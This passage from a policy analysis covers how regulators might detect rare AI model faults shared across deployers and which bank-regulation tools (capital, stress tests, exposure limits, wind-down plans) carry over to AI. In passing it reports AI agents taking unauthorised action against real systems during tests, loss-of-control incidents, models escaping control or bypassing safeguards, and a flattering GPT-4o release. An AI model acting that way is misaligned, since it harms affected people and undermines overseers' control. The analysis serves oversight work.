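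But a provider that has every answer its model gave does not know which ones are wrong. Suppose it runs an automated check that catches half of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the good ones. Each month the check flags 25 faulty summaries and about 1,000 good ones, so only about one flag in 41 is correct. With a few reports from deployers, the provider would know what to look for.

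The provider also rarely learns what happens after the model answers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes incidents in which a developer sees its model help with a weapon but cannot see any harm that follows, because the harm happens outside its systems. In the example of the dropped "not", a hospital may see the harm while the provider sees only a normal-looking summary. Providers can't monitor copies of a model that customers run on their own computers, or find out whether a rival's model makes the same mistake.

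A provider may not want to know, either. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors carefully creates evidence that a regulator can use against it. If the evidence comes too late to prevent harm but can still prove responsibility, companies "will naturally prefer ignorance". They were writing about companies that use AI, but providers have the same incentive. In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told US Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" with unreleased models.

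Providers sometimes disclose embarrassing failures. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two leading developers and Britain's AI Security Institute published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. But the developers could choose what to publish. A legal duty to look for shared faults would help only if a provider that found and reported one could expect a lighter penalty than a provider that had not looked.

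### Reports to a public supervisor

A public supervisor could collect reports from every provider and from deployers, and could then notice mistakes that several rival models share. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse that would look for warning signs across AI companies, but only in models they use internally. ARI and its allies want the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, because under voluntary transparency the companies decide what to disclose. Neither proposal directly addresses small faults scattered across hundreds of deployers.

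Monthly reporting could take too much staff time. If each report takes half a day, 500 companies would spend 250 working days a month on reporting. That could be worthwhile if the fault reverses medical advice, but not if it garbles meeting notes. But the supervisor does not need every company to report. If 100 of the 500 reported all their cases, it would still receive about 10 cases a month, and the companies would spend only 50 days. It would also receive about 10 if all 500 took part but noticed only a fifth of their cases.

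The supervisor would then have to recognise that the reports describe the same fault, which a hospital might record as a medication error, an insurer as a wrongly refused claim, and a law firm as a misquoted contract. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and that analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Even deciding what to report can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them.

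Searching for patterns also produces false alarms. Suppose the supervisor tracks 1,000 kinds of problem and investigates any whose monthly count is so high that chance would produce it only 1% of the time. Chance alone would then trigger about 10 investigations a month. But a suspected AI fault is easier to check than a suspected housing bubble. The supervisor could ask the provider to have the model summarise 100,000 suitable documents, which should produce about five cases if the fault is real. Reed and colleagues note that an AI agent's individual responses are unpredictable and hard to reproduce. This makes a single mistake hard to explain, but a large test can still measure how often it occurs.

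Keeping the reports confidential is a more serious problem. They would show which companies use AI, for what, and where it fails. Competitors would want this information, and attackers could exploit a fault before the provider fixed it. A government could also misuse the reports, for example to find out what a newspaper or an opposition party has asked an AI model to do.

Most of these dangers come from the documents themselves, and the supervisor can count cases without them. It could start by collecting the date, the model version, the type of fault and the amount of harm, while an independent body keeps the companies' names. The law could also forbid other agencies to use the reports. Financial supervisors already hold confidential figures on hedge funds' borrowing, so governments have some experience of this. But someone would have to read the documents to investigate a serious case,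 and a later government could change the law.

A supervisor that found a fault might also be unable to act on it. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, where companies develop most of the leading models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. Many of the financial stability committees that governments set up after 2008 also lack that power.

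A national supervisor also sees only part of a worldwide market. If 25 of the 500 companies are in its country, it can expect two or three cases a month at most. Reed and colleagues warn that providers could face contradictory rules if every country regulates them, and that their home governments may object. Countries could agree on a common format for reports and exchange monthly totals without agreeing on the rest of AI regulation.

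### Regulators who know one sector

In many countries, existing regulators already do much of this work. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies they studied received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed. Reporting duties mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes, so the duties fall on the companies that use AI rather than those that develop the models.

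These regulators are well placed to learn about harm because they already deal with the companies and hear from their customers. The 2026 Mills Review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that changes to shared models can affect many firms at once, in ways that "may not be visible within any one firm". It recommended that the authority build an AI system to help supervise firms. Reed and colleagues think such a system should also look for risks that arise because firms share technology.

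If the 500 companies are spread evenly over ten sectors, each regulator has about five cases a month to find. That may be enough to notice a problem, but the regulator might blame software that is common in its sector rather than the AI model the software uses. A failure can also start in one sector and do most of its damage in another. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power grid or telecom network. If the system failed, it could cause a financial crisis by stopping payments and trading.

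A sector regulator may also lack the power to investigate the source of a fault. When Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X, it could examine how X protected its users from them. According to Reed and colleagues, it had no power to investigate how the separate Grok service had created them. Finance is a partial exception because EU and British authorities can oversee some technology suppliers directly.

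Regulators can overcome some of this by sharing what they find. Four British regulators, responsible for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, already cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum could help them notice a fault that affects both banks and social networks, but it doesn't include a health regulator.

Sharing may also make companies less willing to look for faults. Reed and colleagues describe a firm that finds bias in its AI system through monitoring that the Financial Conduct Authority requires. The finding could be evidence that the firm has broken data protection law and the EU AI Act. Regulators could reduce this problem by agreeing not to penalise a firm for a fault that it reported promptly and had taken reasonable care to avoid.

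### Managing without a new overseer

Companies could instead assume that nobody will spot such faults in time, and prepare to withstand them. Danielsson and Uthemann made a similar argument about banks, because crises nearly always surprise the authorities. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will not work for AI because the technology changes too fast and is hard to measure. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers. But a verifier that inspects one company at a time would miss the rare fault for the same reason the company does. A verifier that compared all its clients might find the fault, but it would then be doing part of an overseer's job.

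Resilience is valuable because it works even against faults nobody has discovered. A pharmacist who checks every prescription against the patient's original records can catch a dropped "not" without knowing that the model has made the same mistake elsewhere. If all 500 companies have someone check each summary for one minute, and these checks catch 90% of the faulty ones, harmful cases fall from 50 a month to 5.

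But a million checks take nearly 17,000 hours a month. That much checking is reasonable for prescriptions, which someone should be checking anyway, but it would cancel much of the benefit of using AI for routine work. If the companies knew about the fault, they could check only the sentences where it mattered until the provider corrected the model. Keeping an alternative model helps even less. Most of the companies have seen nothing wrong, so they have no reason to switch, and the alternative may make many of the same mistakes.

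Deployers could also get information through their contracts. Reed and colleagues describe British rules that require financial firms to make sure their outsourcing suppliers tell them about developments that could seriously affect the service. These rules encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. Deployers could similarly ask AI providers to tell them about any fault that another customer has reported.

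Reed and colleagues expect providers to resist making promises about how AI agents will perform, because the agents are so unpredictable. A promise to pass on reports should be easier to keep. It could bring much of the benefit of a supervisor without creating one, at least for faults in a single provider's models. But it would depend on companies reporting a strange case even when they had seen only one, and a provider that feared lawsuits might describe the fault vaguely or wait until it had a fix ready.

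### What companies must report now

The EU AI Act contains two main duties to report serious incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, which need not involve many firms failing together. An ordinary tool for summarising documents may not count as high-risk, and if it doesn't, the company using it would not have to report under the first duty.

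Most cases of the rare fault would also be too minor to report. The Act defines four kinds of serious incident, all of which require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. If two of the 50 cases in a month caused serious injury, the authorities might receive two reports, perhaps in different countries, and the other 48 cases would stay in the companies' own records.

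A comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found that neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in the other jurisdictions they studied, and none of the reporting duties they examined requires anyone to combine reports from different providers. The EU's AI Office could still compare the reports it receives, but these cover serious incidents reported by providers, not small faults noticed by deployers.

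Members of the US Congress put forward three major bills on advanced AI in late 2026, and none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. It describes no duty in any of the three to combine information across deployers. This is only weak evidence that no such duty exists, because a short comparison could easily leave out a clause on reporting.

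An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act came closest to collecting reports in one place. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarizes the July text, describes a new Commerce Department official who would receive incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about that version, indicates that the reports would come from developers of the most advanced models or from the public. The official could have looked for patterns in the reports, but would have learned of many deployers' cases only if the developer had learned of them first. A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would require companies to notify the Commerce Department of certain incidents within seven days, according to PYMNTS.

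All three late-2026 bills would have someone test advanced models, and the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills put much of that testing before release. Such tests can find common or severe faults but are a poor way to find rare ones. If a tester had the model in the example summarise 5,000 documents, there would be a 78% chance that the fault never appeared. The first evidence of it would then probably come from the companies that use the model.

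## Which tools of bank regulation carry over to AI, and which do not?

An overseer that found a fault shared by many companies would also need ways to limit the damage. Bank regulators can require capital, limit exposures, run stress tests and lend in an emergency. Mehta, whose government clearinghouse is discussed above, offers the most detailed plan for adapting such tools to AI. The plan covers only models that AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most advanced models, use internally, and not products spread across many deployers.

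### Mehta's plan for AI laboratories

In the first part of the plan, laboratory staff, outside researchers and government evaluators send the clearinghouse reports of dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws. A coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists who have agreed in advance what to do. The coordinator also looks for patterns, such as one trick that bypasses safeguards at two laboratories. For the United States, Mehta suggests dividing the job between the agency that administers export controls and the one that evaluates AI models. Neither agency can currently demand such reports, so the plan would start as a voluntary trial.

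In the second part, three scores determine how strictly a laboratory must control each model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

- *C* is the computing used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations.
- *A* is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry.
- *R* is its reach, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

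Mehta's worked example is a research agent that has about 400 users inside a laboratory and can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. With *C* at 3 × 10²⁶, *A* at 0.70 and *R* at 0.15, its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has revealed only some of the tools the agent can use, so Mehta gives *A* a range of 0.55–0.85 and *R* a range of 0.10–0.25, then uses the top of each. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier.

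Mehta wants secrecy to put a laboratory at a disadvantage in this way. In the example, though, the tier depends more on reach than on autonomy. Proving that *R* was exactly 0.15 would lower the score to 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, while the score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵ if the laboratory proved that *A* was exactly 0.70.

The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has full access to the model. The example agent has had 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588 because the laboratory's own staff did most of the testing. The strictest tier requires 1,000. The laboratory could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff or 412 from fully independent testers with full access, which gives it a reason to use outsiders.

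The third score, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures from 0 to 1 how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Given its scores, the agent could not write to the pipeline until an independent audit, and the laboratory could not give it more users or tools. All the thresholds are illustrative.

Laboratories whose failure would do the most damage would form a systemic tier with stricter requirements. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities advance quickly. Mehta proposes tracking this with a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of these laboratories is rising. Like the credit-to-GDP gap, the index would inform a public decision but not determine it. But autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders. If every model became twice as autonomous, no model's autonomy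 score, *A*, would change, and the index would not reflect the advance unless it showed up in the benchmark results that Mehta also includes.

### From laboratories to deployers

Mehta starts with internal models because laboratories often use their most capable versions internally first, and few rules cover that use. Mehta calls products a natural second phase, but covering them would take more than widening the plan's scope. A laboratory can list an internal agent's 400 users and cut off the agent's access to a pipeline the same day. A provider with thousands of customers may not know what they use its model for, and cutting them off would itself do harm.

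The formula would have to change too. Training compute roughly indicates what a model could do if it escaped control, but it is a poor measure of the harm from ordinary mistakes. Suppose an older model with a *C* of 10²⁵ summarises documents for thousands of companies. If its autonomy is 0.1 and its reach is 1, its ECAR is 10²⁴, about a thirtieth of the research agent's first score, even though a fault in it would affect far more organisations. A score for shared products would need to measure how important the work is and how hard the model is to replace, instead of compute.

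Mehta also lists four ways in which AI differs from banking. An auditor can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, but there is no similar equation for an AI system's capabilities. No market continuously reprices a laboratory's risk. AI advances over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. And if safeguards fail, AI has no equivalent of a central bank acting as lender of last resort to the financial system in a crisis.

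The difference in speed affects every tool. According to a March 2026 speech from the BIS, regulators have introduced at least 50 major global banking reforms since the crisis and are still implementing some of them. AI rules that took as long would come into force after companies had stopped using the models they were written for. The other differences matter more for some tools than for others.

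| Tool | Why it works in banking | Does AI have the same condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Money can cover losses from any source | Only for harm that money can repair |
| Systemic surcharges | Banks report their business in common units | Partly, since usage is easier to count than importance |
| Stress tests | Supervisors can impose a scenario and compare firms | Largely, but not for faults nobody has imagined |
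| Exposure limits | A bank has many other borrowers to choose from | Weakly, since there are few leading providers |
| Disclosure | Investors and lenders can react to it | Weakly, though deployers might react |
| Wind-down plans | Another bank can take over the deposits | Partly, if someone pays for the transition |
| Emergency lending | A central bank can supply the missing money | Only if money is what is missing |

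### Capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. Capital and bank losses are both measured in money, but one agent may leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and nobody has a defensible way to combine the three into a single figure. Capital can also cover any kind of loss, whereas staff time spent reviewing an agent's actions cannot replace a missing backup.

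Safeguards also don't add up the way capital does. Suppose an agent would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards. Staff review prevents half of it, and backups let the company undo 80% of whatever gets through. Review alone removes 50 units and backups alone remove 80, but together they remove 90 rather than the 130 that adding them would suggest.

The third difference is that some harm is irreversible. Once an agent has published patients' medical records, no later payment can make them private again. Only prevention helps against such harm, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model of many agents.

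This is a strong argument about irreversible harm, but capital could still help with harm that can be reversed. If a faulty model leads insurers to underpay claims, they can pay the difference later, and a provider with enough capital or insurance could compensate them. Bank capital doesn't undo every harm either, such as a family's loss of its home. Much of its value to the public is that it lets a bank with losses keep operating. If a hospital's AI model fails, a working substitute would do more than money to keep the hospital running.

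Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggested a different counterpart to capital. Large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, so regulators could require the developers of leading models to invest proportionally in safety research, with closer scrutiny for those of systemic importance. This might prevent some failures, but it would not absorb losses as bank capital does, because the provider would already have spent the money. A provider could also meet the requirement with research on catastrophic risks that did nothing to reduce small errors in document summaries.

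The way banks calculate expected losses carries over better. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan it would lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee similarly multiply the chance of a harmful action, how severe the harm is after any recovery, and how much the agent can reach. But one cyberattack can raise all three at once, and multiplying their averages then underestimates the expected harm. Suppose that in nine weeks out of ten the chance is 1%, the unrecovered share is 10% and the reach is 100, for an expected harm of 0.1. In the tenth week, an attacker raises them to 10%, 50% and 500, for an expected harm of 25. The average expected harm is about 2.6 per week, but multiplying the three averages gives only about 0.4.

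### Surcharges for systemic importance

Greg Jensen, one of the investment chiefs at the hedge fund Bridgewater, argued in September 2026 that governments should regulate the largest holders of AI computing power like systemically important banks. Computing power is easy to count, but it does not show who depends on a provider. The number of requests is a better guide, though a request for a joke counts the same as one for a drug dosage. Regulators could ask deployers to mark their important uses, as EU financial firms already do in their registers of technology contracts.

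Nagaraj and Lee give a reason for the surcharge to rise with the number of deployers. An attacker who wants to do widespread damage gains more from breaking into a model when more companies depend on it, while the attack may require the same resources. In the earlier example of a shared shock, average harm across deployers in the worst 5% of cases was 22. If doubling the number of deployers doubled the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%, that figure would rise to 42, an increase that a flat charge per deployer would not reflect.

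They also show why companies would spend too little on prevention if left to themselves. Each company protects itself against failures that would come back to hurt it, but not against those it would pass on to others. This reasoning holds even if no company is careless. In their simulation of 200 connected firms, minimum requirements based on how far each firm's failure could spread cut expected harm by 39%, though that figure is illustrative.

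Extra capital would do little against many of these harms, so a surcharge would have to take another form. Mendonca and Baily (2026) think no post-crisis banking tool translates directly to AI. They propose that systemically important providers prove that they have backup systems and that their customers could switch to another provider. These measures would help more with outages than with shared errors, because a backup copy of a faulty model has the same fault.

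### Stress tests

Stress tests carry over best because a supervisor can impose a scenario without knowing how likely it is. Mendonca and Baily suggest testing for the failure of a major cloud provider, a regulatory shock to a dominant model, and a disruption to chip supplies. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) bases its scenarios on real events, including the 2010 flash crash and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Nagaraj and Lee warn against relying on past cyberattacks, because most came from profit-seeking criminals, who may avoid the targets whose failure would do the most damage to the system.

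A test could reveal whether deployers' backup plans conflict. Suppose three providers handle 50, 30 and 20 units of work, and the two smaller ones can each take on 20% more than they handle now. If the largest fails, its customers need to move 50 units, but the other two can absorb only 10. Each customer may have tested its substitute successfully on an ordinary day. A supervisor would have to ask both the customers and the providers to notice the shortage, as the Bank of England did with funds and the banks they hoped to borrow from.

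An error that leaves the service running is harder to test for. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a credit-scoring model that answers every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse. The paper recommends that firms decide in advance how many errors they will tolerate, as they already do for the length of an outage, and check the model against questions with known answers. A supervisor could run the same check at many firms on the same day. This would show which firms notice errors the supervisor plants, but would not reveal errors nobody has thought of.

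Meng and Chen propose adding a test of what happens when AI traders all receive the same bad signal and then react to the price changes they have caused. They also propose capital surcharges for highly correlated models. These surcharges make more sense for trading than for most uses of AI, because trading losses are in money and trading firms already have capital.

### Exposure limits and substitutes

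Mendonca and Baily want to limit how much a financial firm may rely on one AI provider, just as existing rules limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower. Nagaraj and Lee also prefer limits to the EU and British rules, which require only an assessment of concentration. But a bank that reaches its limit can lend to many other borrowers, while a firm that reaches its limit with one AI provider would have fewer alternatives. Mendonca and Baily cite a figure that three companies have about 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses.

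Suppose three providers each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, and no deployer may send more than a third of its work to any one of them. Every deployer must then split its work equally among all three. A deployer that can manage without a third of its AI survives any single failure. But if losing a third stops its service, its chance of stopping rises from 1% with a single provider to about 3%, and all such deployers stop at the same time. The limit makes deployers alike, as swapping assets did with the two banks, and helps only if each can absorb a partial loss.

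Firms that rely on AI therefore need substitutes that work. *The AI Resilience Gap* states that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". A bank with a fully staffed call centre can lose its AI assistant for a day. But if the assistant works well, the bank will be tempted to cut those staff, and the fallback may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A bank that replaces its system for spotting suspicious payments with AI, then deletes the old one, has no fallback. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* shows how a firm could find where it lacks a substitute by comparing models on each skill it needs, since only one provider's model may be good enough for some skills.

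Limits may also push deployers towards worse models. Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because these models are expensive to train but cheap to run. They suggest making models interoperable so customers can switch more easily, as Open Banking rules did for financial services. Easier switching would help in an outage, but it would not make competing models' errors less alike.

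### Disclosure

Banks publish figures on their capital and risks so that investors and lenders can demand better terms from risky banks. Mehta would have AI laboratories publish how much computing power they use, their safety test results and their number of incidents. Vipra and Korinek would add basic facts about the model and its safety precautions, and access for researchers. But harm to others costs an AI company's shareholders money only if it eventually reduces the company's profits, so they have little reason to consider most of that harm when they value its shares.

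Even in banking, market prices were a poor guide to shared risk before 2008, so the lack of a market price is less of a handicap for AI than it sounds.

Deployers have more reason to react than shareholders, because a fault can damage their own products. To react, they need to know which model is in the software they buy and when the provider plans to change it, but neither proposal lists this information. Supervisors need to know which important services depend on each model, and some of that information should stay confidential. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that American states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

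### Wind-down plans

Large banks must plan for their own failure so that authorities can close them without interrupting essential services. Mehta proposes similar plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency, partly because writing them would reveal hidden dependencies. Voluntary promises may not last. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing under some conditions, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

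Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* describes two earlier failures of companies that hosted other organisations' computing. UKCloud, which served British public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022. The government provided £20 million to keep it running, and by February 2023 its customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption. Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered bankruptcy in June 2023 and kept operating while some of its lenders committed up to $200 million.

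Both cases suggest that an orderly exit depends on having money available in time. Switching AI providers would be harder than moving money to another bank. A customer can take its data, but the new model may give different answers to the same instructions, so the customer must test it before relying on it.

If a provider ran out of money, a buyer with enough computers and staff could keep the same model running, and deployers might notice little change. The buyer might have to negotiate with the lenders that financed the data centres. *Internet Policy Review* gives the example of a separate company that borrowed $27.3 billion for a Louisiana campus that Meta will lease. But if the authorities shut a model down because it is dangerous, no buyer can keep it running, and every deployer needs a substitute at once.

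### Emergency lending

A central bank can stop a bank run because it can create the money the banks lack. The same remedy could work for an AI provider that cannot pay its bills. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges governments to prepare now to resist demands for rescues if the AI boom collapses. A government can keep a service running without saving the company, as it did when UKCloud went into liquidation and government money gave customers more time.

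Money does not repair a faulty model, and Mehta warns that no equivalent of emergency lending exists if a misaligned system spreads, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. For ordinary faults, however, a provider that keeps the previous version ready to run has something like an emergency reserve. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days and restored an earlier version for everyone. This remedy works only if someone notices the fault and the previous version does not share it, and it does not undo harm already done.

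### Does the plan borrow function or only form?

Mehta anticipates the objection that the plan copies the ratios, tiers and buffers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and that its scores would be estimates built on other estimates and could make people feel safer than they are. Mehta replies that the plan borrows each banking tool's function, not its form, and that the scores are a first attempt at measurement, which trials should correct or refute.

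The reply holds for the systemic tier, which would put the most important firms under the strictest oversight, as in banking, but not for capital. Capital absorbs losses, while Mehta's "safety buffers" are tests, audits and restrictions that make losses less likely. The countercyclical buffer would also work differently. Bank regulators release it in a crisis, whereas Mehta's controls would relax when progress slowed and tighten in an emergency. These controls might restrain a boom, but they wouldn't build up anything that regulators could release afterwards.

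The proposed trials might not show whether the scores are wrong either. They would simulate events such as the theft of a model and measure how quickly people responded, how long the intruder stayed, and how well the laboratory reported the event. A laboratory could do well on all of these even if ECAR had no connection with harm. A better test would be to score many deployments in advance, then check whether those with high scores had more or worse incidents.

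Banking also shows the risk of basing a requirement on a rough estimate, as regulators did before 2008 with the 20% risk weight on triple-A mortgage securities. Banks also chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models, so the Basel Committee set a floor on the results. If a bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard method gives 100, the bank must use 72.5. Partly for the same reason, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. These would make it harder for a laboratory to score itself too favourably, but an error in the tables would affect every laboratory's score.

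Multiplying estimates compounds their errors. Meng and Chen's proposed AI Monoculture Index is the product of three estimated quantities, so if each is 50% too high, the index is more than three times its true value. Like delta-CoVaR and SRISK, such scores are safer for choosing whom to examine first than for setting requirements. In Mehta's example, an examiner could visit the laboratory to find out whether the agent's reach is closer to 0.15 or 0.25 before anyone assigned the agent to a tier.
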